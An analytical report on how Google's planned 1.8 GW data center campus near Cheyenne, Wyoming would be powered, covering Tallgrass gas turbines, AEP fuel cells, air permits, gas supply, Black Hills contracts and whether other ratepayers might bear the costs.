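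Tallgrass's two large turbines would supply 1.16 GW of the 2.1 GW and AEP's fuel cells 0.70 GW, which leaves about 0.24 GW for smaller turbines. This breakdown is an estimate, since nobody has published a full list of the generators. Tallgrass told federal regulators in the summer that its choice of generators was "not yet final and may change", according to measuredai.

MATR mistook the fuel cells' 702 MW capacity for the size of the data center. At full output, the fuel cells could carry 39% of the campus's load. In August, however, measuredai put the fuel cell plant at about 650 MW, under an air permit that allows up to 900 MW. No company has explained the difference between 650 and 702 MW.

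### Why supply has to exceed load

Under Cheyenne's large-load tariff, a customer must have generating capacity equal to at least 115% of its actual peak monthly load. For a load of 1.8 GW, that is:

1.8 GW × 1.15 = 2.07 GW

The requirement depends on how much power Google draws, so it would start small and rise as the buildings open. Enerdata expects demand to increase between 2027 and 2030.

The planned 2.7 GW is about 0.6 GW more than the tariff requires, probably because of the size of the largest machines. Each of Tallgrass's two big turbines, together with its steam equipment, would produce 580 MW. If the campus had only the required 2.07 GW and one of these turbines stopped, the remaining 1.49 GW would be 310 MW less than the data centers need. With 2.7 GW, the same failure would leave 2.12 GW, enough to keep them running.

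Turbines also have to stop for planned maintenance, sometimes for weeks. If one big turbine broke down while the other was out for inspection, the campus would have about 1.54 GW, which is 260 MW short. Google would then need batteries or power from elsewhere, or would have to run fewer computers. The companies have not published a reliability study, and these figures hold only if everything else is working and the plants can produce 2.7 GW at Cheyenne.

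That last assumption matters because gas turbines produce less power at high altitude. Manufacturers rate them under standard conditions, at sea level and 15°C. A turbine takes in a nearly fixed volume of air, and at Cheyenne's 6,200 feet the air pressure is about a fifth lower than at sea level. Each cubic meter therefore holds less oxygen to burn fuel with, and less gas passes through the turbine to turn it. Cool weather makes up for some of the loss, since cold air is denser. For Tallgrass's pair of large turbines, measuredai gives a combined reduction of 12.7%:

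1.33 GW × (1 − 0.127) = 1.16 GW

The air permit that Tallgrass received in July 2026 shows a larger gap. It covers 42 turbines with a combined rating of 2.76 GW under standard conditions but only 2.20 GW at the Cheyenne site. The 2.76 GW is easy to confuse with the 2.7 GW in Google's contracts, but it includes 24 temporary turbines and excludes the fuel cells and the grid connection.

Later that month Tallgrass asked to change the fleet to 56 turbines, with a total capacity of 2.58 GW under standard conditions and 1.83 GW at the site. If those totals count the two large turbines at a combined 1.33 GW under standard conditions and 1.16 GW at the site, the smaller turbines would drop 46%, from 1.25 GW to 0.67 GW. Thin air alone can't explain a loss that large. The site figure may also reflect a limit on how many of the smaller turbines can run at once, or it may leave out some of the backups.

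### How realistic 10 gigawatts is

In its July 2025 announcement, Crusoe gave no date for reaching 10 GW. It named natural gas and future renewable energy as the power sources but did not say how much either would supply. When Crusoe announced the sale to Google in November 2026, it did not give the campus's size.

A 10 GW campus would need more generating capacity than all of Wyoming had in 2024. *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* (Jean, 2026) compares the 10 GW load with federal data showing that the state's power plants had a combined summer capacity of 10.8 GW that year. With the tariff's 15% margin, the campus would need 11.5 GW of capacity.

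The gas supply is also far too small for a 10 GW campus. Tallgrass is building a branch pipeline to the site that can carry 419,000 dekatherms a day (a dekatherm is a million British thermal units). An efficient gas plant uses roughly seven dekatherms to make a megawatt-hour, so the pipeline could support about 2.5 GW running around the clock. That suits the current plan, but a 10 GW campus powered by gas would need about four such pipelines.

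Some signs suggest that the companies want room to expand. Tallgrass bought another square mile of ranch land in July, and six of the ten line connections at the new Black Hills substation are reserved for future use. Both would be sensible precautions even if the campus never reached 3 GW, and the spare connections could serve other customers. 10 GW of data centers would cover about 4,000 acres at the density of Google's present plan, compared with 716 now.

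### Comparison with Wyoming's electricity use

The campus would use about 15.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at constant full load, or 12.6 TWh at an average of 80% of that load.

Jean wrote in January that 2.7 GW was nearly three times Wyoming's entire power use, and in June she attributed the comparison to unnamed industry analysts. Neither article gives the state's consumption. For the claim to be right, Wyoming would have to use a little over 0.9 GW on average, or 8 to 9 TWh a year.

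Annual use of 8 to 9 TWh is too low to fit Wyoming's other figures. The state's 10.8 GW of power plants would generate about 95 TWh a year at full capacity, and AP reported that the state exports almost three-fifths of what it generates. If the remaining two-fifths came to only 8 to 9 TWh, the plants would be running at less than a quarter of their capacity on average. Coal and wind, the state's main sources, normally run well above that. If the plants averaged 45% of capacity, about 17 TWh a year would stay in Wyoming.

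Official sales data indicate the same amount. Customers in Wyoming bought roughly 17 TWh a year in the early 2020s, including about 3 TWh for households, according to the US Energy Information Administration.

| | Annual use | Compared with all Wyoming customers | Compared with Wyoming households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus at 80% of its full load | 12.6 TWh | About three-quarters | About 4 times |
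| Campus always at full load | 15.8 TWh | About nine-tenths | About 5 times |
| 2.7 GW of plants running nonstop | 23.7 TWh | About 1.4 times | About 8 times |

The press claim is wrong because the data center would not consume all the output of the reserve plants, and because the figure used for the state's electricity use is about half the real amount. The campus would still nearly double Wyoming's electricity demand if it ran at full load.

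The effect on the local utility would be greater. Black Hills' Cheyenne utility has never served more than 439 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout*. It set that record in July 2026, after data centers had helped raise its peak by about 41% in three years. Google's load alone would be 4.1 times the record. If the campus and the utility's other customers peaked together, total demand would be about 2.2 GW, or five times the record.

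Other large projects besides Google's are waiting there. Howland reports that the utility is working on 3 GW of near-term data center projects and sees another 2.5 GW of "emerging opportunities". These totals include prospects as well as signed customers, so some of that load may never appear.

### Comparison with other AI campuses

Project Tembo would be among the largest AI campuses under development, but not the largest. The best comparison is Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, because much of it has been under construction since 2024 or 2025. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that worked on its financing, describes a 1.2 GW site with eight buildings. That is an average of 150 MW per building, compared with 450 MW for the four Google plans in Wyoming. Crusoe's separate 900 MW project for Microsoft brings the Abilene total to 2.1 GW, more than the 1.8 GW Google plans near Cheyenne.

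Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a project of similar size. Meta said in 2025 that the campus would reach 2 GW by 2030 and could eventually grow to 5 GW. Both Hyperion and the Wyoming campus have a planned size and a larger potential one, so a fair comparison is between Hyperion's 2 GW and Google's 1.8 GW.

Closer to the site, Related Digital (2025) broke ground in Cheyenne on what it then called a 302 MW campus. A few years earlier, it would have been one of the larger data center projects in the country. It is about a sixth the size of Google's 1.8 GW campus, although Related Digital's figure may include only the computers, while Google's also has to cover cooling.

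### How many AI chips 1.8 gigawatts could run

The campus could probably run between 700,000 and 1.6 million of Google's AI chips. Google has not said what it will install there, so any number depends on assumptions about the chips and the buildings.

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). When it introduced its Ironwood generation in April 2025, it said a full group of 9,216 chips would use nearly 10 MW. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the equipment that connects the group. The buildings that open from 2028 onward will almost certainly use newer chips. These may each draw more power, in which case the campus would hold fewer of them but could still do more computing.

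Some of the 1.8 GW will not reach the computers. Google reports that its data centers worldwide use about 9% more electricity than the computers inside them, mostly for cooling. The figure could be higher in Wyoming, where Google plans to use air-based cooling to save water, according to Авдеев. Air-based cooling usually takes more electricity than evaporating water. The campus will also need ordinary servers, storage and network equipment.

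| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus power for each watt of computing | 1.25 W | 1.10 W | 1.10 W |
| Share of computing power used by AI chips and their equipment | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Power per chip | 1.5 kW | 1.1 kW | 1.0 kW |
| Number of chips | 720,000 | 1.3 million | 1.6 million |

In the middle case, 1.8 GW divided by 1.10 leaves 1.64 GW for computing. Ninety percent of that is 1.47 GW, enough for 1.3 million chips at 1.1 kilowatts each, or about 145 full Ironwood groups. The power per chip affects the total most. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.5 kilowatts would by itself bring the total below a million chips.

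## How will the electricity be generated?

Natural gas would supply nearly all of the campus's electricity, and most of the generators would be on Tallgrass's land beside the data centers. In 2025 Crusoe and Tallgrass also promised renewable energy, but none of the companies has since announced a wind or solar plant for the site.

| Equipment | Owner | Capacity at Cheyenne | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
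| Two combined-cycle units | Tallgrass | 1.16 GW | No published date, probably 2028 or later |
| Smaller gas turbines | Tallgrass | 0.67 or 1.04 GW, depending on the air permit | From 2027 |
| Fuel cells | AEP | 650 to 702 MW | By the end of 2028 |
| New gas-fired generation | Black Hills | Probably about 600 MW | No published date |
| Batteries | Google | Unpublished | Unpublished |

These capacities total more than the 2.7 GW in Google's contracts with Black Hills. The smaller turbines and the utility's own plans help explain the difference.

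### The two large turbines

Tallgrass's main machines are two Mitsubishi M501JAC gas turbines, among the largest sold for the American grid. Each one compresses air and burns gas in it at roughly 1,650°C. The hot combustion gases spin a turbine that drives the compressor and a generator. The exhaust leaves at more than 600°C, and its heat boils water to make steam, which drives another turbine. This arrangement, called a combined cycle, gets about a third of its electricity from the steam, without burning extra fuel.

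In May 2026 Mitsubishi Power and Tallgrass announced the "delivery location" for the two machines. The phrase suggests Tallgrass had already reserved them and was deciding where to send them. A reservation would be a large advantage, because manufacturers have sold most of their output for years ahead. Utility Dive's *Big bets on building, acquiring gas* gives the schedule of one well-connected group, made up of the power company NRG, the turbine maker GE Vernova and the builder Kiewit. The group plans to have its first 1.2 GW of combined-cycle plants running by 2029, another 1.2 GW in 2030 and 3 GW more by 2032.

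Mishra (2026), in *Tallgrass, Mitsubishi allocate M501JAC turbines to Cheyenne Power Hub*, wrote that workers could begin installing parts of the first turbine unit in July 2026, but Enerdata's *Mitsubishi Power will supply gas turbines (1.15 GW)* (2026) reports that only deliveries would start then. Deliveries alone are more likely, because Tallgrass was still moving earth in June and received its air permit on 2 July, and a turbine of this size needs a deep concrete foundation before workers can install it.

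A combined-cycle plant usually takes two to three years to build, and crews tend to finish the steam equipment last. In principle, Tallgrass could run the gas turbines alone until the boilers and steam turbines are ready, but it has not said whether it will. The gas turbines alone would provide about two-thirds of the plant's full power, at much lower efficiency.

### The smaller turbines and the air permit

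The rest of Tallgrass's fleet consists of much smaller machines, many adapted from aircraft engines. Mitsubishi's FT8, for example, is based on the engine that powered early Boeing 737s. Turbines of this type can arrive on trailers and reach full power in about ten minutes. They have no steam stage, so they turn only 35 to 40% of the gas's energy into electricity.

Tallgrass wants temporary units to power the first data center buildings and supply the electricity that the large turbines need to start. It wants permanent units to provide continuous power alongside the large turbines and back them up.

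The state's air permit lists every turbine because each is a source of pollution. Tallgrass asked to change the list on 21 July, less than three weeks after receiving the permit.

| | Permit of 2 July 2026 | Amendment requested on 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| Large turbines | 2 Mitsubishi M501JAC | 2 Mitsubishi M501JAC |
| Smaller turbines | 16 permanent and 24 temporary, based on GE models | 30 Baker Hughes NovaLT16 and 24 Mitsubishi FT8 |
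| Total number | 42 | 56 |
| Capacity under standard conditions | 2.76 GW | 2.58 GW |
| Capacity at the site | 2.20 GW | 1.83 GW |

The amendment increases the number of small turbines from 40 to 54 but reduces their combined capacity because the new ones are smaller. The 40 in the original permit average about 36 MW each under standard conditions. A NovaLT16, an industrial turbine not derived from a jet engine, produces about 17 MW, and an FT8 produces about 30 MW. The 30 NovaLT16s and 24 FT8s together produce roughly 1.2 GW. Adding the two large turbines brings the capacity to the total in the amendment.

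Tallgrass has not publicly explained the change. Turbine supply is a likelier reason for the smaller fleet than Google dropping one of the five data center buildings, since the published load stayed at 1.8 GW. GE's small turbines have long waiting lists too, and a company in a hurry may take whatever it can get. Using thirty 17 MW turbines to generate 500 MW is impractical if larger ones are available.

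The amendment was still pending in August, and nothing published since then shows that Wyoming has granted it. The large turbines are on both lists, so they depend less on the outcome than the small ones, which Tallgrass needs first. Federal clean air rules generally bar a company from installing a large new source of pollution before getting a permit for it.

### Black Hills' own plant

On 6 October Black Hills announced its long-term agreements with Google. The next day, Pattanaik (2026) reported that the utility would spend $1.8 billion on new gas-fired generation for the campus. Preparations had started in the spring. By June, according to Black Hills Corp., the customer had advanced the utility more than $200 million to pay manufacturers for equipment with long delivery times. Evans told analysts in August that this equipment would not cover the full 1.8 GW.

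Black Hills' costs elsewhere suggest the plant's likely size. RTTNews' *Black Hills Gets Green Light For $280 Mln Lange II Power Project* describes a 99 MW plant in Rapid City, South Dakota, with six large piston engines that burn gas or diesel. At $280 million, that plant costs $2.83 million per megawatt. At the same price, $1.8 billion would buy about 640 MW. If it buys the 590 MW that Авдеев expects to come through the public grid, the price is $3.05 million per megawatt, which is plausible after another year of inflation in the turbine market. So the 590 MW is probably Black Hills' own new generation, perhaps with some purchased power in the early years.

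It is less clear whether Black Hills's 590 MW would come from additional machines. Tallgrass's amended fleet and AEP's fuel cells would together provide 2.53 GW at the site. Adding the 590 MW would bring the total to 3.12 GW, about 0.4 GW more than the 2.7 GW in the contracts. The simplest explanation is that the contracts leave out Tallgrass's temporary turbines, which would be gone by the time the campus is complete. Black Hills could also own some of the small turbines on Tallgrass's list. That would fit the timing, since Tallgrass cut its planned capacity in July while Black Hills was negotiating to build some of its own. Neither company has said where the Black Hills machines will stand or who will make them.

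### How the fuel cells work

AEP's plant will use solid-oxide fuel cells, named for the thin ceramic sheet at the center of each cell. At around 800°C, this ceramic lets charged oxygen atoms through but blocks electrons. Air flows along one side of the sheet and fuel along the other.

1. Natural gas is mostly methane. Hot steam breaks it into hydrogen and carbon monoxide: CH₄ + H₂O → CO + 3H₂.
2. On the air side, oxygen molecules pick up electrons and become charged oxygen atoms, or ions: O₂ + 4e⁻ → 2O²⁻.
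3. The ions pass through the ceramic and combine with the hydrogen, which makes water and releases electrons: H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻. Carbon monoxide reacts in the same way and becomes carbon dioxide.
4. The electrons cannot return through the ceramic, so they travel back to the air side through a wire. That flow is the electric current.

Each cell produces less than a volt, so Bloom stacks many together and packs the stacks into cabinets. Electronics convert the cells' direct current into the alternating current the campus uses. The reactions make more water than the first step needs, and the cabinets recycle some of it as steam, so they use no outside water in normal operation.

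The overall reaction in a fuel cell is the same as in burning methane, so a given amount of gas yields the same amount of carbon dioxide. A fuel cell emits less per megawatt-hour only if it uses less gas. It can make carbon capture easier, because the carbon dioxide leaves on the fuel side of the ceramic and can stay separate from the nitrogen in the air.

### Fuel cells or turbines?

Fuel cells are much more efficient than small gas turbines, but not clearly more efficient than Mitsubishi's M501JAC turbine. A new Bloom fuel cell can turn up to about 65% of the gas's energy into electricity, but this falls toward the low fifties as the cells age, and the owner has to replace the stacks every several years. Mitsubishi advertises about 64% for its turbine in a combined-cycle plant under ideal conditions. Both companies leave out the energy that escapes in water vapor, so their percentages are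 comparable but somewhat overstate efficiency.

The fuel cells look much more expensive than combined-cycle plants. *AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant* (Bret Williams, 2026) gives a budget of $4 billion, or $5.7 million per megawatt. Recent estimates for combined-cycle plants in the United States have mostly been between $2 million and $3 million per megawatt. The comparison is not exact, since AEP also plans carbon capture equipment, according to Telecompaper, and the $4 billion may include some of it. A federal investment tax credit, normally 30%, could be worth up to $1.2 billion and bring the cost down to about $4 million per megawatt.

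AEP's customer pays the higher price mostly to get power sooner. Bloom builds the cabinets in a factory and said in 2025 that it could make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, 702 MW is a little over four months of production, while a large turbine ordered now may not arrive until the 2030s. Reliability is another reason, because the campus loses only a fraction of a megawatt if one cabinet fails but would lose 580 MW if a single M501JAC unit failed.

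### What AEP bought, and why there are three figures

AEP agreed in 2024 to buy up to 1 GW of fuel cells from Bloom and placed a first order for 100 MW. In January 2026 it bought the fuel cells for the Wyoming plant for about $2.65 billion. The rest of the $4 billion would go to installing and connecting them, and to anything else AEP counts as part of the plant.

The three published capacities seem to come from different stages of this plan. The air permit allows at most 900 MW, which is also the amount that remained in the 1 GW agreement after the first order. Companies often request a permit for the largest plant they might build because changing the permit later takes time, as Tallgrass is finding with its turbines. In July, Tallgrass told federal regulators that AEP would connect about 650 MW. AEP announced 702 MW in October.

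The last two figures differ by 8%. AEP may have enlarged the plant over the summer, or both figures may describe the same plant, with 702 MW being the capacity of the cabinets and 650 MW the power AEP expects to deliver. Fuel cells lose output as they age, so an owner that has promised steady power installs more than it needs at first, and the thin air at Cheyenne may also reduce output a little. The difference hardly matters for the campus, since 52 MW is less than 3% of its load. But if the $2.65 billion paid for the full 900 MW, AEP would have about 200 MW of fuel cells left over for another customer.

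AEP also protected itself in case the Wyoming project failed. Its chief financial officer said it could sell the fuel cells to the data center customer for their cost plus about 10%, and the customer could install them at another site, which "could be anywhere in the U.S." That would be hard to do with a half-built combined-cycle plant. In June the two sides extended the deadline for meeting the contract's conditions but kept a decision date in December 2026. AEP's October announcement suggests that it expects to go ahead.

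### Batteries and the grid connection

Google has not said how large its batteries will be. They would probably run for minutes and not for hours, because their most useful job is to cover the time between the failure of a large machine and the start of its replacement. If one M501JAC unit stopped and the backup turbines took ten minutes to reach full power, the batteries would have to supply:

580 MW × 1/6 hour = about 97 megawatt-hours

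That is a modest size for a modern grid battery. Batteries could also absorb sudden swings in the computers' power demand while the fuel cells run steadily. When thousands of AI chips work on the same training job, they tend to start and stop together, so the campus's demand can jump or fall within seconds. If the fuel cells had to follow those swings, rapid changes in temperature could crack their ceramic.

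All the generators at the hub would feed one large substation on Tallgrass's land, at 230,000 volts. Transformers there would lower the voltage to 34,500 volts, and about twenty lines, each a mile and a half long, would carry the power to the data centers. Each line would carry around 90 MW at full load. Two half-mile lines would connect the substation to the public grid through the new Black Hills substation.

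This link lets the companies use the plants for more than Google's needs. Jean reports that plants built for customers on the large-load tariff will eventually become part of the wider grid. Tallgrass told federal regulators that equipment at the connection would cap the flow from its hub onto the utility's network at 600 MW, about a third of the power the campus is built to use.

The grid can also back up the campus, but only partly, because the local utility is far too small to replace 1.8 GW at short notice. A serious fault at the shared substation could cut off the turbines, the fuel cells and the grid at once, leaving Google dependent on its batteries and the backup generators that the tariff requires it to own.

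### The gas supply

The gas will come from the Rockies Express Pipeline, a 1,700-mile line that Tallgrass operates from western Colorado toward the Midwest. Tallgrass is building a 36-inch branch to the site for $57.3 million, less than 1% of what it expects to spend on the power hub.

The branch's 419,000 million British thermal units (Btu) a day would support about 2.5 GW if every plant needed 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour, or 2.7 GW at 6.5 million. The large turbines should need about 6.5 million. That estimate is the 4,295 million Btu an hour that the North Dakota Department of Environmental Quality lists as the rating of an M501JAC at another plant, divided by the roughly 665 MW that one unit at Cheyenne would produce under standard conditions.

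The small turbines are less efficient. They need around 10 million Btu per megawatt-hour, so how much power the pipe can support depends on which machines are running.

| Machines running | Output | Gas per megawatt-hour (million Btu) | Gas per day (million Btu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both large turbines | 1.16 GW | 6.5 | 181,000 |
| All the fuel cells | 0.70 GW | 7 | 118,000 |
| Small turbines, on the remaining gas | 0.50 GW | 10 | 120,000 |
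| Total | 2.36 GW | | 419,000 |

The pipe can therefore support nearly 2.4 GW from this mix, more than the 1.8 GW the full campus would need. With the large turbines at full power and the fuel cells supplying the rest, the campus would burn about 290,000 million Btu a day, or 70% of what the branch can carry. If one large turbine were out of service and small ones filled the gap, it would burn about 333,000 million Btu a day.

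The pipe could not feed every planned machine at full power, especially if Black Hills builds its plant at the hub and draws from the same branch. That shouldn't matter, because many of the machines are backups. An interruption to the gas supply is a greater risk, because the turbines and fuel cells all depend on one branch and nearly all the backup capacity also needs gas. Extreme cold can freeze equipment at gas wells, as it did across Texas in February 2021, when homes also need more gas for heating. None of the companies has published a plan for storing fuel at the site.

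### The order in which the plants should start

Tallgrass officials told Jean in June that the first generators would start running in 2027. These are almost certainly small turbines, since the temporary units are meant for early power and the large ones take years to build. Service to the data center would follow in early 2028. According to Enerdata, demand will rise from 2027, which could reflect electricity used to test equipment in the first building before its computers start work.

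AEP wants the fuel cells in service by the end of 2028, its deadline for claiming the tax credit. It can install them in stages, so some could produce power well before then.

The large turbines have no published completion date, but Tallgrass expects the number of workers building the power hub to peak at 2,740 in early 2028. Projects are seldom close to finished when their workforce peaks, so the combined-cycle plant probably won't reach full power until late 2028 or 2029. Black Hills' generation may come even later. Enerdata expects demand to stop rising in 2030, so the utility has until about then to complete its share.

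Google could open a good part of the campus before the large turbines are ready. If the amended permit is approved and the small turbines provide 670 MW, they could serve about 580 MW of load with the 15% reserve that the tariff requires. That is more than an average Google building on the site would draw. Adding the fuel cells would raise the figure to about 1.2 GW, enough for two buildings and much of a third. The small turbines would burn about 50% more gas per megawatt-hour than the combined-cycle plant, so relying on them for long would be expensive.

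This makes the air permit the most immediate risk to the schedule. If the amendment is long delayed, Tallgrass would still have a permit for turbines it no longer plans to use when it needs to install the ones for 2027. Financing could also delay the project. Tallgrass asked federal regulators to rule by 1 September so that it could begin raising funds for the hub that month, and a late ruling would have delayed the fundraising.

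AEP could lose a tax credit worth more than $1 billion if it is delayed a few weeks past the end of 2028. Black Hills has the most left to do. It would normally need a certificate from the Wyoming Public Service Commission and an air permit before building a plant of this size. The commission took about four months to approve the much simpler substation, which the utility applied for in January 2026 and began building in June.

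## Who sells Google the power, and could other customers end up paying?

Black Hills will sell Google all of its electricity, including the power that Tallgrass and AEP generate. Wyoming law and the utility's tariff should keep the cost off other customers' bills as long as Google remains a customer and pays its own. Other customers are more likely to end up paying if Google leaves early, or if its contract ends before it has paid off the plants. The companies have not published the terms that would determine who pays in those cases.

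### From the generator to Google's meter

Black Hills, the utility, would buy power from Tallgrass's turbines at the substation on Tallgrass's land and sell it to Google at the data center. It would buy and resell power from AEP's fuel cells in the same way. None of this power would enter Black Hills's own transmission network.

Tallgrass described these sales in a July 2026 application to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power. According to measuredai, Tallgrass wrote that the generators would "sell the entirety of the output to BHE" (Black Hills Energy), which would then serve the data center "through a retail sale". Yet in its state air permit application, Tallgrass had called the same complex a "behind-the-meter power generation facility", and Crusoe gave county commissioners a similar impression with the phrase "bring your own power".

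Black Hills will own the power before Google gets it, though the phrase has some basis because the plants will stand beside the data center and exist mainly to serve it. The FERC application covers the power sales, so it is a better guide to who pays than the air permit, which covers pollution.

If Google bought directly from Tallgrass, a failed deal would cost those two companies money and leave Black Hills' other customers mostly unaffected. Selling the power through the utility gives the Wyoming Public Service Commission authority over the final sale, so the commission can insist on terms that protect those customers. But the utility then has to buy power and build plants for a single customer, and it might still owe money for them if that customer stopped paying.

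Google had reasons to accept a middleman. Utilities usually have the exclusive right to sell electricity in their territory, so a direct sale might not have been legal. Google also likes its data centers to have a grid connection. In November 2025 Amanda Peterson Corio, its head of data center energy, said it would consider plants beside its data centers only "in markets where it is regulatorily allowed" and while working to connect them to the grid.

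The 600 MW cap on flow from Tallgrass's hub to the wider grid doesn't restrict how much Black Hills can buy, because the power it resells to Google never crosses that connection. The cap protects a small local network from too much surplus power. But if the data center closed, the cap would let less than a quarter of the roughly 2.5 GW that Tallgrass and AEP plan to install reach another buyer, unless someone built a bigger connection or another data center on the site.

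Tallgrass asked FERC for a waiver for the substation and the short lines that feed it, probably from the federal rule that owners of transmission equipment must let other companies use it on published terms. It also said it would soon apply for permission to sell power at market prices. Tallgrass requested a decision on the waiver by 1 September, but nobody has reported one. Google and Black Hills announced their contracts a month after that date, so FERC had probably not refused by then, although the companies could have made the contracts depend on its approval. A refusal would be more likely to delay Tallgrass's financing than to change who sells power to Google.

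### The contracts with Black Hills

Google advanced money for generating equipment under a temporary agreement because the utility, Black Hills, needed to order the equipment before it had a long-term contract with Google.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Black Hills and its customer sign the reservation agreement |
| Early May | Black Hills reports $201 million in advances |
| 30 June | Advances reach $285 million |
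| July | The companies raise the ceiling to $377 million and extend the agreement to 31 August |
| 6 October | Black Hills announces long-term agreements with Google |

Google might advance up to $377 million, and neither company has said whether Google paid the last $92 million. Black Hills Corp.'s *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to investors, describes the purchases as equipment for "potential company‑owned generation".

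Google could have gotten its money back if the talks had failed. Black Hills said it would have raised the cash from its credit line, short-term loans and share sales. It had about $657 million available on the credit line at the end of June, so a refund of $377 million would have used more than half. Black Hills could also have resold the equipment, probably easily given the shortage of turbines.

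The October agreements removed most of that risk. According to Enerdata, they run through 2048, about 20 years from the start of service in 2028. But they also created a larger and longer commitment, because Black Hills will now invest $1.8 billion of its own money in gas-fired generation, Pattanaik reported.

It isn't clear what happens to Google's advances. In June, Black Hills Corp. called them "refundable contributions in aid of construction", which is slightly odd because a contribution is normally a customer's permanent payment toward equipment. The utility can't charge anyone again for the part of the cost that a contribution covers. A refundable advance is closer to a loan. If Black Hills returns the money and pays for the plant itself, it has to recover the full cost through Google's rates over many years. measuredai found nothing in the utility's public tariffs on how to treat such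 advances.

Black Hills has a strong reason to own the plant, because a regulated utility earns a return on its own investment but not on what a customer contributes. In Colorado this June, Black Hills requested a 10.5% return on equity, with equity making up 51% of its capital. On those terms, a $1.8 billion plant would earn shareholders about $96 million a year at first, compared with the $169 million the whole company earned in the first half of 2026.

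News reports have begun to refer to the seller, Black Hills, as Bright Horizon. Howland was already doing so by 25 November. According to the South Dakota PUC, that state's utility regulator, Black Hills had agreed to merge with NorthWestern, a utility group in the same region, and to become Bright Horizon Energy when the merger closed. Google's supplier is still the Cheyenne utility, whose legal name is Cheyenne Light, Fuel and Power.

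### AEP's contract for the fuel cells

Google has a separate 20-year agreement with Cheyenne Fuel Cell, LLC, to buy everything the fuel cells produce. AEP owns about 92% of Cheyenne Fuel Cell. *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the contract as "take-or-pay", which means Google has to pay even when it doesn't use the power.

This seems to conflict with the FERC application, in which all the fuel cells' power goes to Black Hills. Both accounts could be right if Black Hills buys and resells the power while Google guarantees AEP's income. Such a guarantee would help other customers, because AEP would rely on Google for payment rather than on the utility. The companies have not explained how the payments fit together.

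Neither company has announced the decision due under the contract in December 2026. If the Cheyenne site fails, AEP could use its right to sell the fuel cells to Google for about $2.9 billion. AEP holds the project in an unregulated subsidiary, so a loss would normally fall on its shareholders, not its utility customers in other states.

### What the power might cost

No company has published Google's price. Carson Kearl, the Enverus analyst, estimates it at more than $100 per megawatt-hour, which would be high for a large user. Across Black Hills' three electric utilities, industrial customers paid an average of $77 in the first half of 2026 and households paid $174, based on revenue and sales in the company's report. Household prices include the cost of local wires that a data center doesn't need.

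The published budgets allow a rough check of Kearl's figure. The low case below assumes that Tallgrass's $7 billion includes the fuel cells, while the high case adds AEP's $4 billion on top. Both cases add Black Hills' $1.8 billion and assume that investors need 10% of the total each year to recover their money and earn a return.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in power plants | $8.8 billion | $12.8 billion |
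| Yearly cost of that investment | $0.88 billion | $1.28 billion |
| The same, per megawatt-hour | $70 | $102 |
| Gas, at $3.50 per million Btu | $25 | $25 |
| Total per megawatt-hour | $95 | $127 |

These totals assume that the campus uses 12.6 terawatt-hours a year, or 80% of its full load. They leave out staff and maintenance, so Kearl's estimate looks about right and may be low. Even at $100 a megawatt-hour, Google would spend $1.26 billion a year on electricity, roughly four times the Cheyenne utility's current annual revenue.

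The price per megawatt-hour would rise sharply if the campus used less power, because most of the cost is for the plants rather than the gas, and someone has to pay for the plants whether or not the computers run.

### The large-load tariff

Microsoft prompted the rules that Google will use. It approached the Cheyenne utility in 2011 about a large data center, and in October 2015 the utility asked the state commission to approve a new tariff, Large Power Contract Service. Microsoft's first project would have added as much demand as a quarter of the area's homes, according to AARP's *Will Data Centers Mean Higher Power Costs in Wyoming?*, and could have grown to exceed demand in the rest of the utility's territory. The utility wanted to keep its other customers from paying to serve Microsoft, or for unused equipment if Microsoft left.

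The commission approved the tariff in July 2016 and called it "the beginning of a controlled experiment". The tariff is open to customers that need at least 13 MW, according to *Innovative Energy Solutions for Wyoming Data Centers* (2024), a presentation the utility gave to state legislators.

The tariff keeps each large customer's costs in a separate account. Google will pay for whatever the utility builds or buys to serve it and will have no claim on the older plants that supply homes and shops. It must also provide its own reserve and backup generators.

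The utility also plans for the two groups separately. In June 2026 it told the commission that from 2027 it would be 95 MW short of the capacity its ordinary customers need, and it recommended new gas plants and batteries. The plan leaves out Google's 1.8 GW, so if household bills rise to pay for those 95 MW, Google's campus will not be the direct cause.

In 2019 the Wyoming legislature passed statute 37-3-116, which covers new customers with negotiated rates. According to AARP's summary, the utility may not make existing customers pay for investments or for direct or indirect costs related to such a customer. This is stronger protection than the tariff alone, because the commission can amend a tariff but not a statute.

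Anthony Ornelas, who heads Wyoming's Office of Consumer Advocate, told AARP that he did not "see a scenario" in which other customers would pay higher rates for plants or power that serve data centers. His office represents ratepayers before the commission, so his view carries more weight than the utility's. But AARP published his comments before Black Hills agreed to invest $1.8 billion for Google.

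Wes Ashton, a Black Hills vice president, told Jean that under the tariff "the cost-causer is the cost-payer". The utility, which serves about 12 data center sites for roughly eight customers, points out that it has requested only one increase in its basic rates in ten years. Ashton said data centers had helped hold rates steady by paying for improvements to the network, though he had no figure for the benefit. Basic rates also exclude changes in the cost of fuel and purchased power, which customers pay through separate charges.

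That record is of limited use in judging the Google deal. Microsoft and Meta mostly buy electricity from the market through Black Hills, which charges them the market price and a management fee. If either left, Black Hills could buy less. *Demand and Distributed Energy Market Integration*, a Black Hills presentation (Schlachter, 2026), lists market energy, contracted plants and plants the utility owns among the ways it can serve a large customer. Google's campus would rely mainly on the last two, and both come with long commitments. No large customer has yet left or scaled back, so nobody knows how well the tariff would work if one did.

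### The new charge for transmission lines

In June 2026 the utility asked the commission for a separate charge to cover the high-voltage lines and substations that large customers need. The charge would apply to every customer on the large-load tariff and to any other customer with at least 25 MW of dedicated transmission facilities. These customers would pay the full cost of new equipment built for them, plus a share of the network that everyone uses.

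Each customer's share of the common network would depend on its load. If the utility added all of Google's 1.8 GW to its current record peak of 439 MW, Google's share would be about 80%. The real share could be much lower, because most of Google's power would not travel over that network.

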